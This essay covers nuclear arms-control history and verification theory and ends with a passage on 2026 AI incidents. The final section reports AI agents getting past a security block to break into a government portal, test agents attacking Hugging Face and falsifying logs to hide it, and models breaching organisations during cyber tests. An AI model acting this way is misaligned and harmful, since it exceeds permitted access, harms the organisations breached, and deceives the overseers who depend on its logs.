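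The 1974 treaty required little, but it added to the methods of verification. Each side promised to give the other geological data about its test sites, which would help estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. A companion treaty of 1976 covered peaceful explosions and allowed foreign observers to bring instruments to the largest of them. Supporters regarded this provision as a precedent for on-site inspection, but nobody used it for years because the United States did not ratify either treaty until 1990.

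The talks that President Carter reopened in 1977 went further. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted ten unmanned seismic stations on their territory, whereas the Soviet Union had offered only three in 1963. Instead of setting a quota of compulsory inspections, the draft treaty would have let either side request one whenever it had grounds for suspicion, and the other would have had to agree or explain why an inspection was unnecessary. The treaty would have lasted only about three years, and Britain refused to accept ten stations. Still, the negotiators had settled most of the questions that could not be resolved in 1963.

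This is good evidence for the first-step argument, because the two governments moved closer on the hardest issue while they were still rivals. But they did not sign a test ban. The Carter administration delayed it to avoid endangering SALT II in the Senate, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the prospects of both. President Reagan then opposed a full ban, arguing that the United States needed to keep testing.

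Even the 1974 limit was stuck in the Senate by this time amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* To help settle the argument, in 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other side's test site with their own equipment. Two years later the governments agreed on stricter checks and brought both treaties into force.

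Testing stopped for other reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, halted Soviet tests that August. The Arms Control Association lists no Soviet tests in 1986, but the United States carried out 14 that year, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. A protest movement formed in Kazakhstan in 1989 after radioactive gas escaped from underground tests, and the republic's government closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991. Gorbachev announced another halt that October, and partly in response, Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. The Kazakh protests complicate the claim that moving tests underground removed the public's reason to object, although the protests succeeded only once Soviet citizens were free to organise.

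Formal negotiations on a full ban began in 1994 and produced the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The American Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. It is doubtful that the treaty constrains the United States much. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that American weapons laboratories have confirmed every year that they have no technical need to resume testing. The treaty probably constrains China more, because China had conducted only 45 tests before it stopped, compared with 1,030 by the United States.

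### The dispute over tests in 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His officials later accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and estimated its yield at ten tons. China denied the charge. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the international monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but it can confidently identify an explosion only if the yield is about 500 tons or more. The head of the organisation that runs the network said the data could not show what caused the events.

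American officials said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, a method of weakening the seismic signal that American researchers had raised in Geneva in the late 1950s. In 2026 the United States exploded conventional charges in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The monitoring network is far better than what negotiators had in 1963, but settling a dispute over a suspected test this small might still require an inspection. The 1996 treaty provides for inspections, but only once it is in force.

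American plans remain unclear. The Express Tribune's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026) reports that a State Department official said in February 2026 that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. Kimball cites an internal document in which the agency responsible for American warheads planned to carry out Trump's directive before the end of 2028. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was keeping to its moratorium. But Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* adds that President Putin had promised to match any full American test, and that officials had orders to prepare the Arctic test site in case it was needed. Neither country had announced a test explosion by then.

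### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly limits countries without nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race. The promise to negotiate sets no numbers or deadlines. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably explains some of the difference, though alliances and cost also discouraged governments from building a bomb.

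The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without nuclear weapons some influence over testing. Its preamble repeated the 1963 pledge to seek a full test ban, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to the Arms Control Association, American support for a test ban was crucial to winning their agreement. The 1963 pledge thus helped keep a full ban under discussion, even if the United States and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing by 1995.

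### SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, after almost seven years of negotiation. SALT I had not limited MIRVs, and SALT II partly corrected that omission. Neither side could have more than 820 ICBMs with multiple warheads or put more than ten warheads on a new type of ICBM. Satellites could not see inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them.

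Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, and they largely did until Reagan exceeded one in November 1986. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 42 fewer MIRVed ICBMs in 1985 than the limit allowed, but he attributes the size of the force mainly to cost. SALT II was deeper than SALT I on paper, but its ceilings were high enough that neither side had to give up much.

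### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty was a much sharper break. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In December 1979 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless the two sides agreed on limits first. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. The Soviet Union refused, because it had hundreds in place and the United States had none.

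Six years later Gorbachev accepted this idea and extended it to shorter-range missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. About 155 of the Soviet missiles were old SS-4s and SS-5s that the government would have retired soon anyway. But it was still producing the SS-20, and without the treaty it had no plan to scrap the 654 it destroyed. Unlike the SALT agreements, the treaty made both governments destroy modern weapons that they would almost certainly have kept.

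The inspections were as unusual as the cuts. Inspectors checked the initial counts, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited former bases at short notice. Each side could make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, starting at 20 a year and falling to ten. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Inspectors also lived for years beside missile factories at Votkinsk in Russia and in Utah, where they could check what left the plants.

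The United States also disliked being inspected. American negotiators had demanded the right to go almost anywhere on short notice. When Soviet negotiators began to accept the idea in 1987, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could visit sensitive sites in the United States, and the Americans withdrew the demand. The United States had been able to ask for more access than it wanted to give as long as the Soviet Union was sure to refuse.

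The treaty covered only part of the arms race. The destroyed missiles could carry 4,000 warheads, or about 6 percent of the world's total, assuming three warheads for each SS-20 and one for every other missile. Each government could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles and reuse the nuclear material. Both also kept their missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft.

### The war scare of 1983

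People sometimes credit the INF Treaty to a crisis too. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet warning system falsely reported a launch of American missiles. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1984 that they did not, but a 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisers concluded that some of their fear was probably genuine.

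The scare seems to have affected Reagan. That November he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he told Congress that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The same words appeared in a joint statement with the Soviet Union in November 1985 (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). But Reagan had already used them in a 1982 radio address, and he had proposed abolishing the missiles two years before Able Archer. As with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the main terms existed before the crisis that was later credited for them.

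The events of that autumn initially ended negotiations. The first American missiles reached West Germany in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The two governments did not agree to resume talks until January 1985, and they signed the treaty four years after Able Archer.

The American missiles help to explain the terms because they gave the United States something to trade. Soviet leaders particularly wanted to remove the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. But the missiles alone did not produce an agreement, since Gorbachev's predecessors responded to them by leaving the talks.

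Economic strain also mattered, mostly as a general pressure. Gorbachev told his colleagues in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race, and falling oil prices were making its position worse. But the economy had struggled for years under leaders who made no such offer, and scrapping medium-range missiles saved little compared with total military spending.

Gorbachev is the best explanation for the timing. The proposal, the American missiles and the weak economy were all in place before he took power, but the Soviet position changed only under him. In October 1986 he still refused a deal on medium-range missiles unless Reagan also limited work on missile defences. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the treaty was ready ten months later. The war scare may have made Reagan more willing to listen to him, but without a new Soviet leader the talks would probably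 have made no progress.

### Treaty cuts and unilateral cuts

START I took nine years to negotiate. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads by its counting rules, down from a little over 10,000 in 1990, and halved the number of heavy Soviet ICBMs. Unlike SALT I, it limited warheads as well as launchers and provided for on-site inspection. START II would have gone further by removing all MIRVs from ICBMs, but Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

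Total stockpiles fell much further than these treaties required. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, including retired warheads not yet dismantled. The Soviet Union then had about 40,000 in its active stockpile. In 2026 the world total is about 12,000. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 and China has more than 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

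The American government has published its own yearly totals, which leave out retired warheads. They make it easier to separate treaty cuts from others.

| September of | American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 |
| 1989 | 22,217 |
| 1994 | 10,979 |
| 2003 | 10,027 |
| 2009 | 5,113 |
| 2023 | 3,748 |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967, before SALT, and fell by 29 percent by 1989, while the number of long-range warheads grew. The military was retiring older short-range weapons, which no treaty covered. The stockpile then fell by half between 1989 and 1994. START I did not legally require any of that reduction because it did not take effect until December 1994, although the government had begun to prepare for the treaty before then.

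Much of the fall came from decisions that President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons. Bush promised to withdraw all ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and take others off ships, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side negotiated a treaty or agreed to inspections. The two governments responded to the crisis with quick, deep cuts, but they no longer expected to fight each other. Without inspections, American officials later could not confirm that Russia had done everything it promised.

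The second large American cut, between 2003 and 2009, came mostly from decisions by President George W. Bush. A short treaty he signed with Putin in 2002 limited deployed long-range warheads but let both sides store the ones they removed.

The treaties account for at most roughly 37 percent of the 58,000-warhead fall in the world total since 1986. This upper limit comes from attributing to them the whole reduction from about 10,400 long-range warheads on each side to New START's 1,550, and all 4,000 warhead places on the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, or about 21,700 warheads in total. The counting rules changed from treaty to treaty, so the figure is not exact. The true share is probably lower, because none of these treaties required either side to destroy a warhead and both governments might have made some of the cuts anyway.

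### The end of the limits

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. In November 2024, Russia attacked Ukraine with a new intermediate-range missile, a class of weapon the treaty had banned. The United States has stationed a ground-based launcher in the Philippines that, as the Arms Control Association notes, the treaty would also have banned. As with the missile defence site in Alaska, these actions suggest that the treaty had been preventing some deployments.

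New START limited warheads and launchers and provided for 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep observing the main limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but Trump declined and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. The expiry left the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time in decades.

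Both governments hinted at restraint. In February, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep its forces steady if the United States did. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start talks soon (Fortune, 2026). Six months after the expiry, however, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China.

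Each government also wants the talks to include countries that are reluctant to join. The United States wants limits on China, but China says the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts first. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that Peskov repeated this demand in October.

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), repeats Reagan's sentence about nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of weapons. It contains no limits, dates or inspections, so for now it is symbolic, though it may lead to a deeper agreement.

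### Habits or a thaw

The early treaties left useful rules and institutions. SALT I set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately to settle questions about compliance. In the 1970s, for example, Soviet officials complained that shelters over Minuteman silos hid the work inside from satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. The INF Treaty, START I and New START each had a similar commission. Each also kept SALT I's ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means of verification. START I assigned a number of warheads to each kind of missile, building on SALT II's method of counting by type.

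The INF Treaty owed much less to SALT. Its most important features were the abolition of a whole class of missiles, very unequal cuts and inspections on the other side's territory, none of which the SALT agreements had. SALT I avoided the problem of inspection by limiting only what satellites could count. The late test ban talks and the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions were closer precedents for inspection, but neither brought an inspector into the Soviet Union before Gorbachev changed Soviet policy on inspection.

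Changes in relations explain the timing of the deeper treaties better than the earlier treaties do. The Standing Consultative Commission had been meeting for a decade when the talks collapsed in 1983. The deep cuts and the halt in testing came between 1987 and 1992, as the Soviet leadership stopped treating the West as an enemy. When relations worsened again in the 2010s, the treaties lapsed one after another despite half a century of shared practice. Earlier agreements might have helped improve relations, but there is little evidence of this, since the 1972 accords were followed by the invasion of Afghanistan and the worst tension in twenty years.

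New START is a fairer test of what earlier treaties can do. The IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, points out that negotiators completed it in almost a year because they could start from START I, had a record of working together and had leaders who wanted an agreement. START I had taken nine years. But the two governments failed to negotiate a successor during the 15 years that New START was in force, even though they had the same texts and experience to draw on. Earlier treaties seem to save time when leaders already want a deal, but there is little evidence that they make leaders want one.

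## Why the limits left out what they did

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Interim Agreement, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty each limited one part of the arms race and left a related part unrestricted.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open | What the parties did there | What they would probably have done without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with no limit on number | Underground tests | Carried out 1,177 tests from 1964 on (683 American, 494 Soviet) | Tested more in the atmosphere, but developed much the same warheads |
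| Interim Agreement, 1972 | ICBM and SLBM launchers | Warheads, accuracy and bombers | Fitted MIRVs; Soviet ICBM warheads rose almost fivefold by 1985 | Built about as many ICBM launchers, and perhaps 20 more Soviet submarines |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defended areas, interceptors and large radars | Offensive missiles, and research on defences | Added warheads and continued the research | Built a few more American sites at most in the 1970s, and an American national defence somewhat before 2004 |
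| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft; all warheads | Kept those missiles | Kept most of the 2,692 missiles they destroyed |

The last column is less certain than the others because it rests on plans, trends and what other countries did. Several explanations could account for the gaps, and more than one may be right. The best way to judge each is to look for a case it does not fit.

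### Verification

The first three agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification, and they mostly limited things that each side could detect from outside. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss, and it was the only one of the four with inspectors.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this pattern with a theory of monitoring. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often agree on the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete because a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can also make a state less secure, since someone who checks a base for banned missiles may learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

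In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. A "closed deal", which has no inspectors, can hold only if the state that might arm expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the condition is:

(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the owner would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work.

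Suppose cheating has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon and costs 1 unit, the deal saves 20 units, and the weapon is worth 60. The expected gain from cheating is 5 units, so the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 17 percent. If the weapon is worth 150 units, the expected gain is 14 and the chance of detection must be at least 67 percent. Satellites with a 30 percent chance of detecting cheating would therefore be enough to sustain a deal on the first weapon but not the second.

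Inspectors could raise the chance of detecting violations, but an "open deal" that admits them must also be safe for the state they inspect. If the inspectors learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the deal and using the information. When no level of inspection reveals enough for one side and is safe enough for the other, the two cannot agree on a limit.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem outside the nuclear competition. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because civilian factories could switch to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspections that might have made such limits possible, because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed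 inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces after it had dismantled its banned weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspections could have revealed how his guards protected him.

The theory fits the Limited Test Ban Treaty well. The treaty left out the one kind of test that might require inspectors, and Khrushchev said he objected to inspectors because they would spy. The theory also fits the INF Treaty, which became possible after both governments decided that inspection was less dangerous than they had thought. American engineers developed a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

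The Interim Agreement is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a similar freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, which failed. They argue that the later freeze succeeded because better satellites let both sides count launchers without inspectors. But according to Kieninger, the Soviet Union rejected the earlier freeze because it was behind. By 1972 it had caught up, so the comparison cannot show whether better satellites or the Soviet Union's stronger position mattered more.

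The failure to ban MIRVs is a better test, because a ban on flight tests probably did not require inspectors. The Joint Chiefs had claimed since 1967 that inspectors were necessary, although the evidence suggested that satellites could monitor such a ban. By 1970 the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, John McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own science advisers agreed that American intelligence could monitor bans on MIRVs and missile defences. According to Kieninger, in June 1969 Kissinger had insisted on inspections to defeat Gerard Smith's plan, knowing that Moscow would refuse them.

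Even if the Joint Chiefs really doubted the satellites and a ban on deployment would have needed inspectors, a test ban could have avoided that problem until the United States finished its main series of tests in 1970. Verification therefore explains which limits were practical better than which practical ones governments chose. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical question of enforcing it matters.

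### Advantage

The political scientist John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that American leaders used the SALT talks to channel nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. His earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes two ways to gain an advantage from a treaty. A government can seek stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or equal limits on a weapon more useful to the rival. Maurer also recommends this approach for future talks. His first rule, according to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, is that Washington should not limit technologies in which it has a decisive lead.

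Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) explains why a lead still mattered to American leaders once each side could destroy the other. Green argues that they were not confident that this stalemate would last or that it would make their rivals cautious. They kept seeking better weapons, and they valued arms control partly because it could shift the competition away from numbers and towards quality, where they expected to do well.

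This explanation fits the Interim Agreement best. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. It also explains the failure to ban MIRVs, which the difficulty of verification does not. Before the first talks in 1969, Smith told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests might be the only concession Moscow would accept in return for ending its missile build-up, but Nixon preferred to keep testing.

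Coe and Vaynman doubt that a desire for superiority can prevent an agreement by itself, because a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do so cheaply. The two sides could have signed a treaty that preserved the American lead in MIRVs and saved both of them money. Kissinger proposed something close to this in 1973, but Brezhnev refused. The Soviet Union expected to catch up, so it had little reason to accept permanent inferiority. The desire for superiority can therefore block a deal when the leader expects to stay ahead and the follower expects to catch up.

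NPEC's *Towards More Competitive Long Term Arms Control* summarises Maurer's view that an agreement needs some asymmetry between the two sides, but that large and obvious differences make talks "all but impossible". The INF talks support the second point. In 1981 the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles to give up and the United States had none in place. The two sides reached a deal after American missiles had arrived in Europe.

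The other agreements fit less well. The Limited Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground testing, in which the Americans had far more experience. That may help explain why Washington accepted the treaty, but not why Khrushchev did. In the ABM talks, the American delegation pressed for limits on lasers and other future defences. A government determined to protect its technological lead would have resisted such limits, as the Joint Chiefs did. The strongest counterexample is the INF Treaty, which made the Soviet Union destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, in a class where the Soviets had been far ahead.

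### Bargains with the military

Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests, and Laird tied his support for SALT I to new submarines and bombers. In both cases, the military accepted a limit in one area and received support for its work in another.

These bargains explain why the programmes outside the limits remained well funded, but they do not fully explain why the treaties left them out. Khrushchev had ruled out inspections, and with them a full test ban, before Kennedy wrote his letter to the Senate. In 1972, the new submarine and bomber were already under development.

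Coe and Vaynman attribute such disputes to the verification problem. Sceptics at home want more inspection than the other side will accept. If inspection did not threaten security, a government could agree to as much as its sceptics wanted. This reasonably explains 1963, when the Chiefs objected to a full ban without adequate inspection. It does not explain SALT I, because the Chiefs based their support on the continued development of offensive weapons, which inspection could not have provided.

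Narrow treaties can also help hold a coalition together. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that people with opposing aims can support the same agreement because they expect to benefit at different times. Supporters of disarmament often accept a modest treaty as the start of a longer process, while others may support it because it gives their country an advantage now. A broader treaty might force one group to give up something it wants immediately.

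The Soviet side of the INF Treaty counts against this explanation. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose how disorganised they were. The political leaders outvoted him, overruling the military on a question that had blocked agreements for decades, whereas Kennedy had negotiated for his own military's support.

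A change of leadership may have made this possible. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by the podcast publisher New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can enable arms control. Gorbachev's rise fits her argument, but Nixon's hindered arms control. In November 1968 the outgoing defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that the new administration might need a year to get back to where its predecessor had been. He was about right, according to Kieninger, and the United States kept testing MIRVs in the meantime.

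### Public pressure

Voters could understand fallout more easily than missile accuracy, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty removed the harm that worried them while allowing weapons development to continue. Public alarm is the most direct explanation for that benefit. Underground tests remained legal because a ban on them was hard to verify, but public alarm helps explain why governments wanted to ban the other tests.

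Public opinion also had some influence on the later treaties. By the late 1960s, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, experts and the public widely condemned missile defences, and Congress was reluctant to pay for them. A second wave of anti-nuclear protest followed in the 1980s. The INF Treaty removed missiles that had become a major political issue in western Europe and left alone those at sea, which few people saw. But the protests did not stop the first American missiles from arriving in 1983. Soviet leaders did not have to face voters, so public pressure cannot explain why Moscow agreed in 1987 to terms it had rejected earlier.

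MIRVs are again the main counterexample to this explanation. In June 1969, 45 members of Congress warned that the effects of completing the MIRV tests would be irreversible. The following spring the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Edward Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. This political pressure forced the Nixon administration to propose a MIRV ban, but Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse the offer.

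When the public did pay attention to SALT I, it was likely to focus on the simplest number. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary who dealt with Congress, warned that people might ask why the agreement allowed the United States fewer launchers. The administration could explain that only the Soviet Union was actively building them, but Wright thought this would persuade about 5 percent of Americans. The rest would ask why the United States was not building them too. Congress later demanded equality in future treaties, and the equal limits agreed at Vladivostok were high enough to allow both sides thousands more warheads. In this case, domestic pressure probably made it harder to set a low limit.

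### Weapons that governments no longer wanted

The bleakest explanation is that governments agree to limit only what they were willing to lose. The strategist Colin Gray made the classic case against arms control in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). States that may go to war with each other need arms control, he argued, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing to it until relations have improved so much that they no longer need it.

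The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing Gray, argues that hostile governments will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw on a wider history of weapons and reach the milder conclusion that arms control succeeds most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. They think states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful to them.

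The Interim Agreement fits this pattern closely. The United States did not plan to build more silos, and Soviet construction had already slowed. The agreement did not limit MIRVs, which both governments valued more. In this case the American government was the first to refuse to give up a weapon it considered important, whereas the National Institute for Public Policy is mainly concerned about the conduct of America's opponents.

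The ABM Treaty at first limited something that neither side valued highly. By 1972 Congress had lost faith in Safeguard, the American missile defense system, and the Soviet Union had reduced its plans for missile defenses around Moscow. But the treaty had no expiry date, and by 2001 it forbade tests and interceptor sites that the American government wanted. A limit on something of little value can therefore become a real constraint if it lasts until that thing becomes more valuable.

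The INF Treaty fits badly with the theory that governments give up only weapons they no longer want, because the Soviet Union was still producing the SS-20. Giving up the missile can't itself count as proof that Gorbachev no longer wanted it, or the theory would be impossible to disprove. Production orders and budgets are better evidence, and they show that the Soviet military still valued the SS-20 when the two sides made the deal.

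This treaty fits Gray's paradox better than it fits the simpler claim about unwanted weapons. The two governments agreed to it as their hostility was fading, and it ended after that hostility had returned. But this timing does not show that the agreement was irrelevant. In 1987 both countries still prepared for war with each other, and nobody knew that the Soviet Union had only four years left. The treaty removed missiles that could have been dangerous if relations had worsened again.

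### The conditions for real constraint

Verification limited negotiators' options. Leaders then chose among those options based partly on where they expected to stay ahead, what their military would accept and what the public was demanding. The agreements seem to have constrained the parties most when the following conditions held.

1. **At least one government wanted to do what the agreement prohibited, either at the time or later.** The Soviet Union wanted the SS-20 in 1987, and the United States wanted national missile defences in 2001. The Interim Agreement mostly failed this condition, except perhaps for Soviet submarines.
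2. **The parties had no easy substitute.** Underground tests were good enough for developing most warheads, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to slow that work. They could not reproduce a high-altitude explosion, and the treaty did stop research that depended on one.
3. **Each side could detect important violations without exposing too many of its own secrets.** Satellites made this possible for silos, and limited inspections did so for medium-range missiles.
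4. **Leaders on both sides preferred the agreement to continuing the competition.** Better monitoring could not produce a ban on MIRVs while Nixon expected to benefit from them.
5. **The agreement lasted long enough to matter.** The ABM Treaty had its clearest effect almost thirty years after its signature. The Interim Agreement was due to expire after five.

The first two conditions determine whether a limit would change anything, and the next two whether governments are likely to accept it and keep to it. These can conflict, because Gray was right that a government is less willing to sign a limit on a weapon it wants and has no substitute for. A change in Soviet leadership overcame this difficulty for the INF Treaty. The difficulty was avoided with the ABM Treaty because the United States accepted the limit when it had less use for defences.

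War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as better ones, and SALT I supports this. Nixon considered sacrificing the agreements and the Moscow summit because of the fighting in Vietnam, but he went ahead with both. But the INF Treaty, which went further than SALT I, came only as relations were improving.

Lamberth and Scharre add that agreements are easier when fewer countries need to take part. The nuclear cases are only a limited test of this, because two countries held most of the weapons. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty does show the problem with leaving countries out, since France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

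The five conditions come from a handful of cases, so we should expect them to fit those cases. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s provide a small independent check. The great powers wanted battleships and could easily detect their construction, and the treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. But governments could still build other weapons, and Coe and Vaynman report that they did, so the treaties did not prevent a wider arms race.

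## The AI incidents of 2026 and the agreements that followed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Neither agreement limits what a country or a company may build. They resemble the 1963 hotline more than the treaties that limited nuclear tests or missiles.

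### What happened between June and September

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security measure blocked it. It got past the block, entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. 陈 (2026) calls this the first case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. OpenAI did not notice until a review in August, and it emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

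The largest incident came in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it believed it had isolated. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

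Anthropic also said that its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and it blamed tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

These incidents shocked people because the agents had acted against the instructions of the companies that knew them best, and in the two best-documented cases the company was slow to find out. In December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the change in the issue's importance during his four months in office "unthinkable", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

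The shock was still far smaller than that of October 1962, when two governments prepared to fight a nuclear war. In 2026 the agents stole data and damaged trust, but there are no reports that they killed anyone. The two governments known to have been affected, those of Australia and the United States, are allies. No government threatened another, and no leader had to decide within hours whether to attack.

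An incident that received less attention was closer to the dangers of 1962. According to 陈, CNN reported on 19 September that American forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the report and learned that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A similar mistake about a Chinese ship could have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

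### Talks that began before the incidents

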